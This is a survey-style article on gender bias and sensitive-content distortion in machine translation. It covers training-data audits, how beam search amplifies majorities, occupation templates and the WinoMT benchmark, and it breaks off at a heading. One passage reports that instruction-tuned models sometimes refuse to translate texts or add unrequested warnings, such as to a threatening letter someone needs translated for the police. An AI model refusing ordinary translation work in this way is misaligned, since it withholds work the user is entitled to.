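# Stereotypes and distorted sensitive content in machine translation

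## How machine translation works and what counts as a distortion

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one human language into another. Researchers have worked on it since the 1940s, and most people now use it through a web page, a button under a post or a chatbot. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) gives Google's own figures: more than a billion people a month ask Google for help with a translation, and they translate about a trillion words a month in almost 250 languages. At twenty words a sentence, a fault in one sentence out of ten thousand would occur five million times a month.

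Google Translate began in 2006 with statistical methods based on how often words and short phrases occur. It moved to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses Gemini, Google's family of general language models. Throughout, researchers have worried about two kinds of fault: translations that describe people wrongly or by stereotype, and translations that make insults, threats or sexual content stronger or weaker.

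### How a system learns and how it picks its words

Translation systems traditionally learn from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, such as parliamentary proceedings or film subtitles. Most languages have too little of it, so developers also mine the web. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta did this for a system covering about 200 languages. The developers took large crawls of the web, stripped out the page markup and ran a program that guesses the language of each paragraph. They then split the paragraphs into sentences, guessed the language of each sentence, and discarded any sentence whose guess differed from its paragraph's. Further rules removed lines with too much punctuation or too many repeated characters. Finally, they used a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, to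 find sentences in different languages with nearly the same meaning. The cleaning rules check language and form, so they would not remove a page because every engineer on it is a man.

From the pairs, the network learns to predict a translation one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one). For a source sentence x and a translation made of the words y₁ to yₙ, the model's probability is a product:

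p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the network to make the translations in the data as probable as possible. If the Italian side of the data uses a feminine form for "the nurse" 90% of the time, a well-fitted network will give the feminine form a probability of about 90% when the rest of the sentence doesn't indicate the nurse's gender.

Most machine translation systems use one of two designs. In an encoder-decoder model, one part reads the whole source sentence and another writes the translation, drawing at each step on the source and on the words already written. A decoder-only model has a single part that continues text, so the user supplies an instruction and the source, and the model continues with the translation. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 papers, notes that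 dedicated translation networks learn from parallel text, in which sentences are paired with their translations, while general language models learn mostly from text in one language at a time. English reportedly makes up around 95% of the data for Meta's Llama 3. A stereotype can therefore reach a translation even if it never appeared in a translated sentence in the training data.

Developers often add further stages of training. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied one such sequence, which starts with Llama 2, a general model. TowerBase is Llama 2 after more training on a mixture that includes parallel text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of requests with good responses. General models can take in far more text at once than typical translation networks. The 2025 review gives limits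 of 512 tokens for a typical translation network and up to two million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Gemini's input can at least include a "she" from several pages earlier.

The rule for picking words from a model's probabilities greatly affects the translation. Greedy search takes the most likely word at every step. Beam search keeps several partial translations as it goes and returns the one with the highest total probability. Sampling draws words at random in proportion to their probability. If a model gives "he" 70% and "she" 30% in each of a thousand sentences, sampling would write "she" about three hundred times, while greedy search would never write it.

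In German-to-English translation, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, found that a system using sampling recovered 35% of the cases of "she" in the human translations, while one using beam search recovered 4%. The gap probably overstates the effect, because they stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data to give both systems the same overall quality score. In their fully trained models, which give a cleaner comparison, search pushed the output towards whichever gender's pronouns were more common in the training data. For translation into German that was the feminine "sie", because the same word also means "they" and "you". Search favours masculine forms where those are the more frequent ones. *First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) starts from this amplification and proposes a remedy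 that changes only the search.

François Yvon of the French research body CNRS sees a general limit to machine translation in that what is probably right is not necessarily right. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, relays the remark from a BBC report. The article also cites a medical translator, Carol Bereuter, who found that a machine translation had turned "micro" into "milli", a thousandfold overdose. Bereuter says such errors are now much harder to spot because the text around them reads fluently and naturally.

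### Choices that languages force

Languages differ in how much they require speakers to specify a person's gender. The survey *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into three groups. Genderless languages such as Finnish and Turkish mark gender only in a few words like "sister" and "brother". Notional gender languages such as English also mark it in pronouns like "he" and "she". Grammatical gender languages such as Italian, Spanish and Arabic mark it on nouns, articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs. Anyone who translates from a language that marks gender less into one that marks it more often has to add gender information that the source text doesn't give.

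*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) includes the English sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." English "doctor" has no gender, but an Italian translator must choose between "il dottore" and "la dottoressa" at the first word. On the natural reading, "her" refers to the doctor. It is therefore a gender cue, a word that determines which gender the translation should use, and the Italian should begin "La dottoressa chiese…". A system that writes "il dottore" turns the doctor into a man and makes the Italian for "her" refer to some other woman. Nothing in the sentence indicates the nurse's gender, but Italian still requires a choice between "infermiere" and "infermiera".

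The Hungarian sentence "ő egy orvos" is, word for word, "he-or-she a doctor". An English translation normally uses "he" or "she", though "they" is possible. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, entered a list of such sentences into Google Translate in August 2020. It used "he" for the doctor and the strong person, and "she" for the babysitter, the person who cooks and the beautiful person. Google was by then starting to offer both versions for Hungarian, but only when the user entered a single sentence. The problem persisted in February 2025, when Savoldi and colleagues gave Google Translate and DeepL two Finnish sentences with the neutral pronoun "hän" and both returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

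Human translators also sometimes have to specify a gender that the source text leaves open. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, so the translators into five languages with grammatical gender each had to make the cook a man or a woman.

### Four failures

The clearest failure is to ignore a gender cue in the source sentence. Manna and colleagues show two English-to-Italian examples that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. It translated a housekeeper called "he" as the feminine "la governante" and a farmer called "she" as the masculine "il contadino". A correct translation doesn't prove that the system used the cue. If it writes "la bibliotecaria" for a librarian called "she", it may have used the pronoun, or it may translate every librarian as a woman. Testers distinguish the two with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in "she" or "he", and check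 whether the Italian changes too.

A system can also resolve an ambiguous source by stereotype. These cases have no single correct answer, so researchers measure proportions instead. Manna and colleagues replaced the pronouns in their test sentences with "they" and counted how often the professions were translated as masculine or feminine. They call the resulting shares Prior Bias, and the masculine share was between 75% and 86% in the three models they tested. These shares don't distinguish a masculine default, which makes both the engineer and the nurse men, from stereotyping, which makes the engineer a man and the nurse a woman. A rise in feminine forms is therefore not necessarily progress, since it may only mean that more hairdressers are translated as women. Where the target language allows it, a gender-neutral translation avoids both problems by not stating a gender that the source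 doesn't state.

Unequal accuracy is harder to see from any single sentence. "I'm happy" is "je suis heureux" in French if the speaker is a man and "je suis heureuse" if the speaker is a woman. A system that always writes "heureux" gets the sentence wrong only for women. Comparing accuracy across groups can also show whether a system makes more errors for people with unfamiliar names or speakers of languages with little training text.

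The last failure concerns sensitive content and takes several forms. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, define added toxicity as toxicity in the translation that the source sentence does not contain. It can come from a mistranslation, where a harmless source word becomes an offensive one, as when English "gangly", said of a child, became Catalan "malparit", roughly "bastard". It can also come from a hallucination, where the offensive word corresponds to nothing in the source, as when the French translation of "I love being chubby" included a vulgar word for the female genitals. Their definition leaves out deleted toxicity, where the translation drops or softens an insult in the source. A system could therefore score perfectly on added toxicity by censoring every insult, even though a faithful translation would keep those in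 the source.

A translation can also reverse the meaning of a text without using any offensive words. If it drops the "not" in "I will not hurt you", a reassurance becomes a threat, and a search for toxic vocabulary will miss the error. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) studies critical errors, which are mistranslations that can seriously harm or mislead people. Its categories include reversed or materially weakened statements, toxicity that a translation introduces, deletes or mistranslates, and errors involving names, numbers and health risks. Instruction-tuned language models may also refuse to translate a text or add a disclaimer, an unrequested warning, because their developers train them to decline some requests and they can apply that training to text they only have to translate. Someone who needs a threatening letter translated for the police may then receive a warning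 about its content or no translation at all.

### Harm, and to whom

Calling any of this "bias" is a moral judgement as well as a measurement. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (*Language (Technology) is Power*, 2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained what was harmful about the behaviour they measured, or whom it harmed. In the 2021 framework, Savoldi and colleagues define a biased translation model as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others.

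Representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group. It includes under-representation, as when most of the women in a text become men in translation or when the translation has no grammatical form for non-binary people. It also includes stereotyping, as when a system uses the feminine form for "teacher" and the masculine for the more prestigious "lecturer". Blodgett and colleagues argue that such portrayals are harmful in themselves, whether or not they lead to other harms such as the loss of a job.

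Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities. For example, an office might use machine translations to decide benefit claims. If the translations reverse the meaning of a sentence more often for one language than for another, speakers of the first language will lose claims they should have won. This kind of harm is seldom measured. In the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 papers named allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique that addressed it.

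Unequal quality of service means that a system works worse for some groups than for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy based on a literature review, divides the consequences into alienation, extra labour and loss of the service's benefit, and *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) uses the same division. In the standard translation example, from the 2021 framework, a woman who has her biography translated must spend time correcting masculine forms that a man could leave alone. Savoldi and colleagues class this as allocational harm because a translation service is itself a resource. The two taxonomies keep it separate, which seems more useful here because researchers can measure extra correction work directly, while lost jobs or benefits are hard to measure.

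### One translation and a pattern of translations

"He is a doctor" is an acceptable translation of the Hungarian "ő egy orvos". The pronoun "ő" is gender-neutral, so nobody could call "he" an error without knowing who the doctor is. If a system writes "he" for every doctor and "she" for every nurse, each translation is still acceptable on its own, but together they link gender to occupation in a way the Hungarian does not. Bias therefore has to be judged across the whole set of translations, against a baseline for how often "she" should appear.

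One proposal is that a translation system should choose masculine and feminine forms equally often when the source does not specify gender. Farkas and Németh object that a departure from 50:50 may only reflect the social world, since most occupations do not employ men and women equally. They call a system biased only when it amplifies existing occupational segregation. Their benchmarks are Hungarian census figures, US labour statistics, and a survey of 1,000 Hungarians about which jobs seem masculine or feminine.

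The objection has some force against the 50:50 standard, but none where the source contains a cue, because the share of women in farming is irrelevant to a sentence that calls the farmer "she". Even for ambiguous sentences, training text is a poor guide to the real share of women. Women utter only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament proceedings. One corpus search that Savoldi and colleagues cite found 155 mentions of a "female", "woman" or "lady" doctor against 14 of a "male doctor", which suggests that writers treat "doctor" alone as masculine. Search then turns majorities into near-certainties. The benchmark Farkas and Németh chose does not count this last step as an error, because their "optimal translator" writes "he" for any occupation with more men than women. A profession that is 45% female would therefore contain no women in translation.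 Even translations that were accurate on average could still call a particular woman "he".

There is no generally accepted baseline, and in 2025 Savoldi and colleagues found no consensus on what an unbiased system would be. A figure for ambiguous sentences therefore means little unless its author states which baseline was used.

### The kinds of evidence

Audits of training text measure what a system could have learned, which is only indirect evidence of what it does. Constructed tests, or challenge sets, come closest to isolating a cause because they change one word at a time, but their artificial sentences cannot show how often a fault occurs in ordinary use. Tests on real text give a better idea of frequency but allow less control. Large automatic scans can find rare events such as added insults across many languages, provided the detector works in each of them. Checks on the scoring tools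 test whether such automatic measures are reliable. Incident reports establish that a fault affected someone, but not how often such faults occur. User studies can measure burdens such as time spent on corrections, though usually with small groups. Trials of remedies compare a system before and after a change, and a gain on one test may not carry over to another.

The research is lopsided in ways that affect almost all of these. Of the 133 papers on gender that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, 118 worked with single sentences, 105 treated gender as binary, and only 22 included large language models. Only 40 had people evaluate the translations or report on their own experience of them.

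## Audits of the training text

The most direct way to find out what a translation system could have learned is to examine its training text. Researchers read small samples themselves. For millions of sentences, they write programs that count how often words from a list appear, which is fast but ignores context.

### Who speaks and who appears

The files of Europarl, the parliamentary collection, identify the speaker of each paragraph. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, labelled parallel text in 20 language pairs by matching the speakers' names with a list of members' birth dates and predicted genders. In the ten largest sets, women spoke 32% to 33% of the sentences. These figures are close because the sets contain largely the same speeches, so they amount to a single finding. In the English–French set of 1.44 million sentence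 pairs, men spoke more than women in every age group except the 20-to-30-year-olds, who account for less than 1% of the text.

The French translation of a sentence such as "I'm happy" depends on the speaker's gender, but few sentences in Europarl use "I". A count of male and female speakers is also poor evidence of how the text portrays doctors or nurses, since male members talk about women too.

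*The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) instead counted mentions of people by gender. The researchers chose about ten common English nouns in each of three classes: masculine ("father"), feminine ("mother") and unspecified ("person"). Native speakers translated the list, which covers 55 languages. The researchers then searched 100,000 documents per language from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. On average, masculine nouns made up 0.260% of all words and feminine nouns 0.212%, a split of about 55 to 45. English was almost even. The balance also varied with the kind of text. Lithuanian, for example, leaned masculine in a set of news articles but feminine in Common Crawl. Some matches are false, such as Vietnamese "ba", which means both "father" and "three". The list also contains no pronouns or occupations.

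English text can apparently mention mothers about as often as fathers and still pair most occupations with male words. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens used to train the open language model OLMo. Dolma is general text rather than parallel text, and over 98% of it is English. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

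### Gendered words without a cue

Translators add some of the gender in parallel text. Muller and colleagues found an English headline in a set of translated news about a shark that injured a 13-year-old. In both the Spanish and Catalan versions, the child is a boy. Nothing in the English accounts for the masculine word, so a system trained on such a pair can only associate it with whatever else the sentence contains.

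Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, examined sentences containing a name in Europarl and OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles, with English paired with French, German or Spanish. Their program treated any capitalised word that appears unchanged in both languages as a name, then analysed the grammar of the translation to find masculine or feminine words connected with it. In all six combinations of corpus and language, more than 80% of the sentence pairs with both a name and such gendered words had no "he", "she" or related pronoun in the English.

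The share of the whole text that this describes ranges from 4.2% of the German subtitle pairs to 28.4% of French Europarl. The Europarl figures are less reliable because the program also picks up countries and organisations. The researchers checked 100 French Europarl matches by hand, before looking for gendered words, and only 22 contained a person's name. They counted only pronouns as cues, reasoning that words like "mother" are rare by comparison.

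A gendered word near a name may not describe the named person. In "That was your father, Finn", Finn may be the father or the person listening. When Saunders and Olsen checked samples of the pairs without pronouns, the gendered word plausibly referred to the named person in fewer than a third of them. In the French subtitles, "John" occurs with masculine words 2.2 times as often as with feminine ones, so nearly a third of the gendered words around the name are feminine. A system could learn from this to associate "John" with masculine forms, and then use them for someone else in the sentence.

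### Mismatched and offensive pairs

Parallel text from the web also includes many pairs that are not translations of each other. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to read samples from 205 single-language or language-pair sets in five public collections. The volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each set, and one person judged each line. The table gives the paper's averages for the three collections that contain parallel text, with every language counting equally.

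| Share of lines | CCAligned | ParaCrawl | WikiMatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | 29.3% | 76.1% | 23.7% |
| Right languages, wrong translation | 29.5% | 19.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong language | 9.4% | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| Not language at all | 31.4% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Pornographic | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Offensive | 0.01% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Languages with a lot of text have a larger share of correct lines, so weighting each language by its size raises the overall share to 54% in CCAligned and 51% in WikiMatrix. However, 15 of the 205 sets had no correct lines, and in 11 of the CCAligned languages more than a tenth of the lines were pornographic.

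These are rough estimates. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest sets and on languages that some of them could read, and for other languages they used dictionaries and web searches. The near-zero figures for offensive text are weak evidence that it is absent. If one line in a thousand contains an insult, a sample of 100 lines will contain none of these lines nine times out of ten.

A translation system needs examples of insults to translate insults, so offensive training text is not harmful in itself. The risk of added toxicity comes from pairs that match an obscene sentence with a harmless one. Kreutzer and colleagues give separate rates for wrong translations and for pornography, so their averages don't show how often the two coincide. Their clearest examples of wrong pairs concern facts rather than obscenity. In one, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the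 UK, while its supposed Dutch translation names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. The two sentences match in form but not in content, and a system that learns from many such pairs may produce fluent sentences with invented facts.

They also compared their judgements with the performance of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Across 21 languages, translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences. These results support the view that bad sentence pairs harm translation, but the comparison covered general quality, not toxicity.

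### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Amplification means that a system's output is more lopsided than its training text. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 English sentences that don't specify a teacher's gender, with "teacher" translated into Spanish as "el profesor" in 700 of them and "la profesora" in 300. A well-fitted system that samples from its predicted probabilities will write about 70% masculine forms, while one that always picks the most likely form will write 100%. In the second case, the training text accounts for 70 percentage points and the rule for picking words accounts for the other 30.

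Intermediate settings sample at a lower "temperature", which raises each probability to a power before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5 the system squares them, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and the masculine share rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%.

If a word's masculine share p in the data is above one half, always picking the most likely form raises that share by 1 − p. The increase is therefore largest for words close to an even split. It is 49 percentage points for a word that is 51% masculine in the data and five for one that is 95% masculine.

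Context complicates this, because a system gives different probabilities in different sentences. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 sentences are about primary schools, where 60% of the translations are feminine, and 600 are about universities, where 10% are. There are still 300 feminine forms. A system that picks the most likely form will now write "la profesora" in all 400 school sentences and in none of the university ones. The feminine share rises from 30% to 40%, but the output contains no male schoolteachers and no female university teachers.

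Real systems behave much as this arithmetic predicts, at least in how they build sentences. Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024), in *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, trained encoder-decoder models to translate English into French, German and Chinese, and compared the output with human translations of a million sentences per language that were not in the training data. They measured how often a translation kept the grammatical structure of the English, but did not examine gender. In French, by their word-based measure, the human translators kept the structure 37.9% of the time and the system 44.7%. They tried different ways of picking words and traced the difference largely to beam search. The effect was strongest where the English-like structure made up about half of the training cases, as the sum above predicts.

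Machine translation also uses a less varied vocabulary than human translation, according to *Lost in Translation* (Vanmassenhove, 2019), which suggested that the same favouring of dominant forms might explain why systems exaggerate gender bias. Some support comes from a follow-up, *Machine Translationese*, in which Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained three kinds of system on Europarl, with about 1.5 million sentence pairs each for English–French and English–Spanish. They then had the systems translate their own training sentences, which is the easiest possible test and allows a direct comparison of the training text with the output.

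All nine measures showed less variety in the output. In French, the number of different words per thousand words of text fell from 3.02 to 2.07 with the Transformer, the most recent of the three designs and the one that lost the least variety by most measures. This loss of variety can make feminine forms rarer. The feminine "présidente" occurs 1,490 times in the French training text, against 93,774 for the masculine "président". The Transformer produced the feminine form 617 times, the statistical system 496 times and an older type of neural network 291 times. These counts don't separate English sentences with a gender cue, such as "Madam President", from ambiguous ones, so some of the lost feminine forms may be plain mistranslations.

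Developers tolerate this because search makes translations better overall. When Roberts and colleagues replaced sampling with search, a fully trained model gained 14 points on BLEU, a score for word overlap with human translations.

Search may not be the only cause. Thaler and colleagues used sampling throughout, and the output of OLMo without instruction tuning was still further from an even gender split than its training text. On a scale where 0 means an even split and 0.5 means only one gender, the average occupation scored 0.25 in the text and 0.35 in the output. Part of that gap may come from a difference in counting methods. They counted gendered words one by one in the training text, but in the output they discarded every response that mentioned both genders, which tends to make a split look more extreme.

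### Machine translations that return as training text

People publish machine translations on the web, and developers collect web text to train the next system. If these translations are less varied than human ones, each round of training could in principle reduce that variety further.

A large part of the translated web seems to come from machines. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) took sentence pairs that other researchers had mined from Common Crawl and merged those that share a sentence, so that "hello", "hola" and "olá" become one group. Of the resulting 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, 57.1% belonged to groups with three or more languages. That percentage counts only sentences that have a translation. In the underlying crawls, only 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of distinct French sentences had one.

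Thompson and colleagues inferred from the quality of these translations that machines wrote them. On a quality-estimation score, sentence pairs from groups of only two languages averaged 74.5, and pairs from groups of eight or more averaged 68.3. The decline appeared in all eight translation directions they examined. Sentences in the ten languages with the least text belonged to groups of 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most text, so the problem is probably worst where human translations are scarcest. The makers of ParaCrawl told Thompson and colleagues that, in small languages that popular translation systems support, simple rules to remove the output of website translation plug-ins took out most of the parallel text ParaCrawl had collected.

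The tools that assemble parallel text may add to this. Thompson and colleagues tested LASER, the sentence encoder behind the collection, in seven translation directions. In all seven, it scored machine translations as closer to the source than human translations, by about 2.8 percentage points on average. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring pairs could therefore end up favoring machine translations.

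The harm from such text is easiest to see when two forms are almost equally common. Suppose human translators use the feminine form in 55% of sentences of some kind, so a system that picks the most likely form always writes the feminine. If 30% of the next training set comes from an older system that always writes the masculine, the feminine share falls to 38.5% (0.7 × 55%), and the new system never writes the feminine. In later rounds, the feminine share stays at 38.5% if human text still makes up 70% of the training data, but falls towards zero if the proportion of machine text keeps growing.

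Direct evidence supports only parts of this loop. Thompson and colleagues trained no system, and their crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. The *Machine Translationese* experiments cover a single pass from training text to output, with no second system that learned from the first. It is reasonable to suspect that gender bias grows from one generation of systems to the next, but neither study tested this. Developers can try to limit such growth by filtering out suspected machine translations, and newer systems make fewer of the old mistakes.

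### When the bias enters

An audit of the training text cannot establish what caused a given output. If a system translates "engineer" with a masculine form, the cause may be the translated sentences about engineers, the far larger body of monolingual text that a general model is trained on first, a later stage of training, or the search procedure that selects the output. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and compare the results, or at least test the same model at several points in its training.

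Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, took the second approach with OLMo 3, a later OLMo model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. After general training, the model went through instruction tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. At each stage, the researchers asked the model for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating a gender, 9,600 stories in total, and a second language model judged whether each main character was a man or a woman. The study tested English stories, not translations, so it is only indirectly relevant to translation, through the general language models that people now use to translate.

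After instruction tuning, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the untuned model, and they rose to 2.77 and 3.14 times after the next two stages. The last increase would take an occupation from 50% women to 76%. Differences between occupations were much larger and persisted. After adjusting for training stage, the odds of a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

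One would not have predicted the rise from the instruction-tuning data, where female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and most mentions of the 15 occupations were male. It is also unclear whether tuning caused the first jump, because the untuned model needed a different kind of prompt. It received a first-person opening to continue, while the tuned versions received an instruction to write a story. The three later versions shared a prompt, but the uncertainty ranges around their odds overlap heavily.

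Thaler and colleagues found that the untuned version of the earlier OLMo under-represented women in most occupations. But the untuned OLMo 3 made characters female more often than US labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations Gadhia and colleagues first considered.

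## Gender tests on constructed sentences

Researchers test which genders translation systems use by making up sentences, translating them and counting the genders in the output. The first large tests put each job from a long list into a single sentence pattern.

### Occupation templates

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, took 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics. They put each title into a sentence meaning "he or she is a …" in 12 languages that don't require a gendered pronoun in such sentences, including Hungarian, Turkish, Japanese and Swahili, and used Google Translate to translate the sentences into English. On average, 58.9% of the translations had a masculine pronoun, 11.8% a feminine one and 15.9% a neutral one, and the rest had no detectable pronoun. For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the masculine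 share was 71.6% and the feminine share 4.2%.

The averages combine very different results for different languages. Translations from Hungarian had a feminine pronoun 34.3% of the time, translations from Japanese never did, and most translations from Basque were neutral. The jobs were the same for every language, so these differences must come from the system or the sentence patterns, not the labour market.

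Prates and colleagues argued that even a translator that mirrored the workforce would use "she" far more often. Women made up 35.9% of workers in the average US occupation on their list, while 11.8% of the translations had "she". This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 11.8% is a share of all sentences, including those with a neutral pronoun or none. Among the translations with "he" or "she", about 17% had "she", still less than half of women's average share of the jobs.

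They also tried 21 adjectives, but each percentage is based on only 11 translations. "Shy" came out feminine four times and masculine three times, and "guilty" came out masculine eight times and never feminine. Differences this small are weak evidence about any one trait. Some of the job sentences have a different problem. The paper's example for a nurse is "ő egy ápolónő", but the Hungarian ending "-nő" means "woman", so "she" is the correct translation.

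These figures are out of date. In December 2018, three months after the paper appeared online, Google began offering both a feminine and a masculine version for some single-sentence translations. Google cited no study, so it is not publicly known whether the paper influenced the change.

Farkas and Németh repeated the exercise for Hungarian in April 2020 with 742 occupations, after removing titles that reveal a gender. They used Google's document translation, which still gave only one pronoun per sentence. Their main contribution was a way to score a system that has to choose one pronoun for a whole occupation. In Hungary, 73% of statisticians are women. The best single choice is "she", which misdescribes the 27% who are men. Google wrote "he", which misdescribes 73%. The bias score is the avoidable error divided by the unavoidable error:

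B = (73 − 27) / 27 = 1.7

The score rises steeply for jobs done almost entirely by one gender. Among the occupations with a biased translation, the median score was about 1, but the highest was 173, for a job where 99.4% of workers are of one gender. A few such jobs can dominate an average, which is probably why the building industry came out as the most biased sector and why the bias there was against men.

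The simpler counts of wrong pronouns are easier to interpret. A pronoun is "wrong" if it differs from the job's majority gender in the statistics, or from the gender the public associates with the job.

| Baseline | All jobs with the wrong pronoun | "He" for a women's job | "She" for a men's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US labour statistics | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian public opinion (100 jobs) | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

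Errors against women were more common under every baseline. For the 100 jobs in the opinion survey, Google's translations differed from the census 30% of the time and from public opinion 20% of the time, so they were closer to what people believe about jobs than to who does them. The two can differ a good deal. Only a fifth of the respondents said they had judged a job by how many men and women do it.

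Small changes to a template can also change the result. Farkas and Németh found that starting the sentence with a capital letter, or dropping the optional article "egy", could change the pronoun in the translation. A percentage from a single template therefore depends partly on how that template is written.

The method was easy to apply to chatbots. *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) used occupation sentences in Bengali and five other languages, and found that ChatGPT also assigned gender by occupation. When translating from English to Bengali, ChatGPT replaced singular "they" with a word for a group of people instead of a gender-neutral pronoun, which is an error under any baseline.

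### WinoMT

In a template sentence with no gender cue, neither "he" nor "she" is a mistake. Stanovsky and colleagues wanted sentences with a correct answer, so in 2019 they assembled WinoMT, which became the standard challenge set for gender in translation. It has 3,888 English sentences, taken from two older tests of whether programs can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions people by their roles and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them, as when a doctor asks a nurse to help "her". Human readers agree on such sentences about 95% of the time.

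The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) counts 1,584 sentences that match a stereotype based on US labour statistics (a nurse called "she"), 1,584 that contradict one (a nurse called "he"), and 720 that do neither.

The scoring is automatic. After the system translates all the sentences, a word-alignment program identifies which target word corresponds to "doctor", based on how often words occur together across all the translations. A grammar tool then identifies that word's gender from its ending or its article, and the scorer compares this gender with the pronoun in the English. In a check on samples from every system and language, native speakers agreed with the automatic reading 87% of the time and with each other 90%.

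The procedure needs no human translations, so researchers can extend it to any language with a suitable grammar tool. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) notes that without human translations, WinoMT cannot measure other aspects of translation quality.

WinoMT produces three main scores. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the translated noun has the right gender. The other two are gaps in F1, which combines the share of women translated with feminine forms and the share of feminine forms that are correct (and likewise for men). The gender gap, ΔG, is the F1 for masculine sentences minus the F1 for feminine ones. The stereotype gap, ΔS, is the F1 for sentences that match a stereotype minus the F1 for sentences that contradict one.

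Two imaginary systems show why it is necessary to measure both gaps. One always writes masculine forms. It gets half the "he" and "she" sentences right, with an F1 of 67 for men and 0 for women, so its gender gap is 67. But it does equally badly on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, so its stereotype gap is zero. The other ignores the pronoun and always follows the stereotype. It also gets about half the sentences right, but its gender gap is about zero and its stereotype gap is 100. A small stereotype gap can therefore indicate a strong masculine default. When Stanovsky and colleagues tested the commercial system SYSTRAN on Arabic, the stereotype gap was only 5.3 and the gender gap was 49.4. Saunders and Byrne point out that large negative gaps are no better than large positive ones, because they mean the system favours feminine or anti-stereotypical forms regardless of the sentence.

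In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues found that gender accuracy was poor for nearly all the systems and languages they tested. They evaluated Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SYSTRAN on up to eight target languages each, plus two research systems on one language each. Accuracy ranged from 28.9% for SYSTRAN in Ukrainian to 74.1% for Microsoft in German. Google scored 63.6% in French and 39.6% in Italian. Every system did better on sentences that matched gender stereotypes, in every language.

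"Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation" also reports a test that added "pretty" before each woman's job title and "handsome" before each man's. Google Translate's accuracy in giving the job titles the right gender in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. In one sentence, it had translated a baker referred to as "she" as "el panadero", but with "pretty" added it used "la panadera". The system could therefore produce the feminine form, but the pronoun alone had not been enough to trigger it.

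Newer systems do considerably better in some languages. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, tested Tower+ 9B, a 2025 language model with strong translation skills, on the WinoMT sentences that make the gender clear. It got the gender right in 86.9% of them in Spanish, 75.8% in French, 57.6% in Ukrainian and 51.4% in Russian. The Russian figure understates its ability because Russian speakers commonly use the masculine "врач" for a woman doctor, as the feminine "врачиха" can sound rude. Even an ideal translation would therefore lose points.

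### Whether the model uses the pronoun

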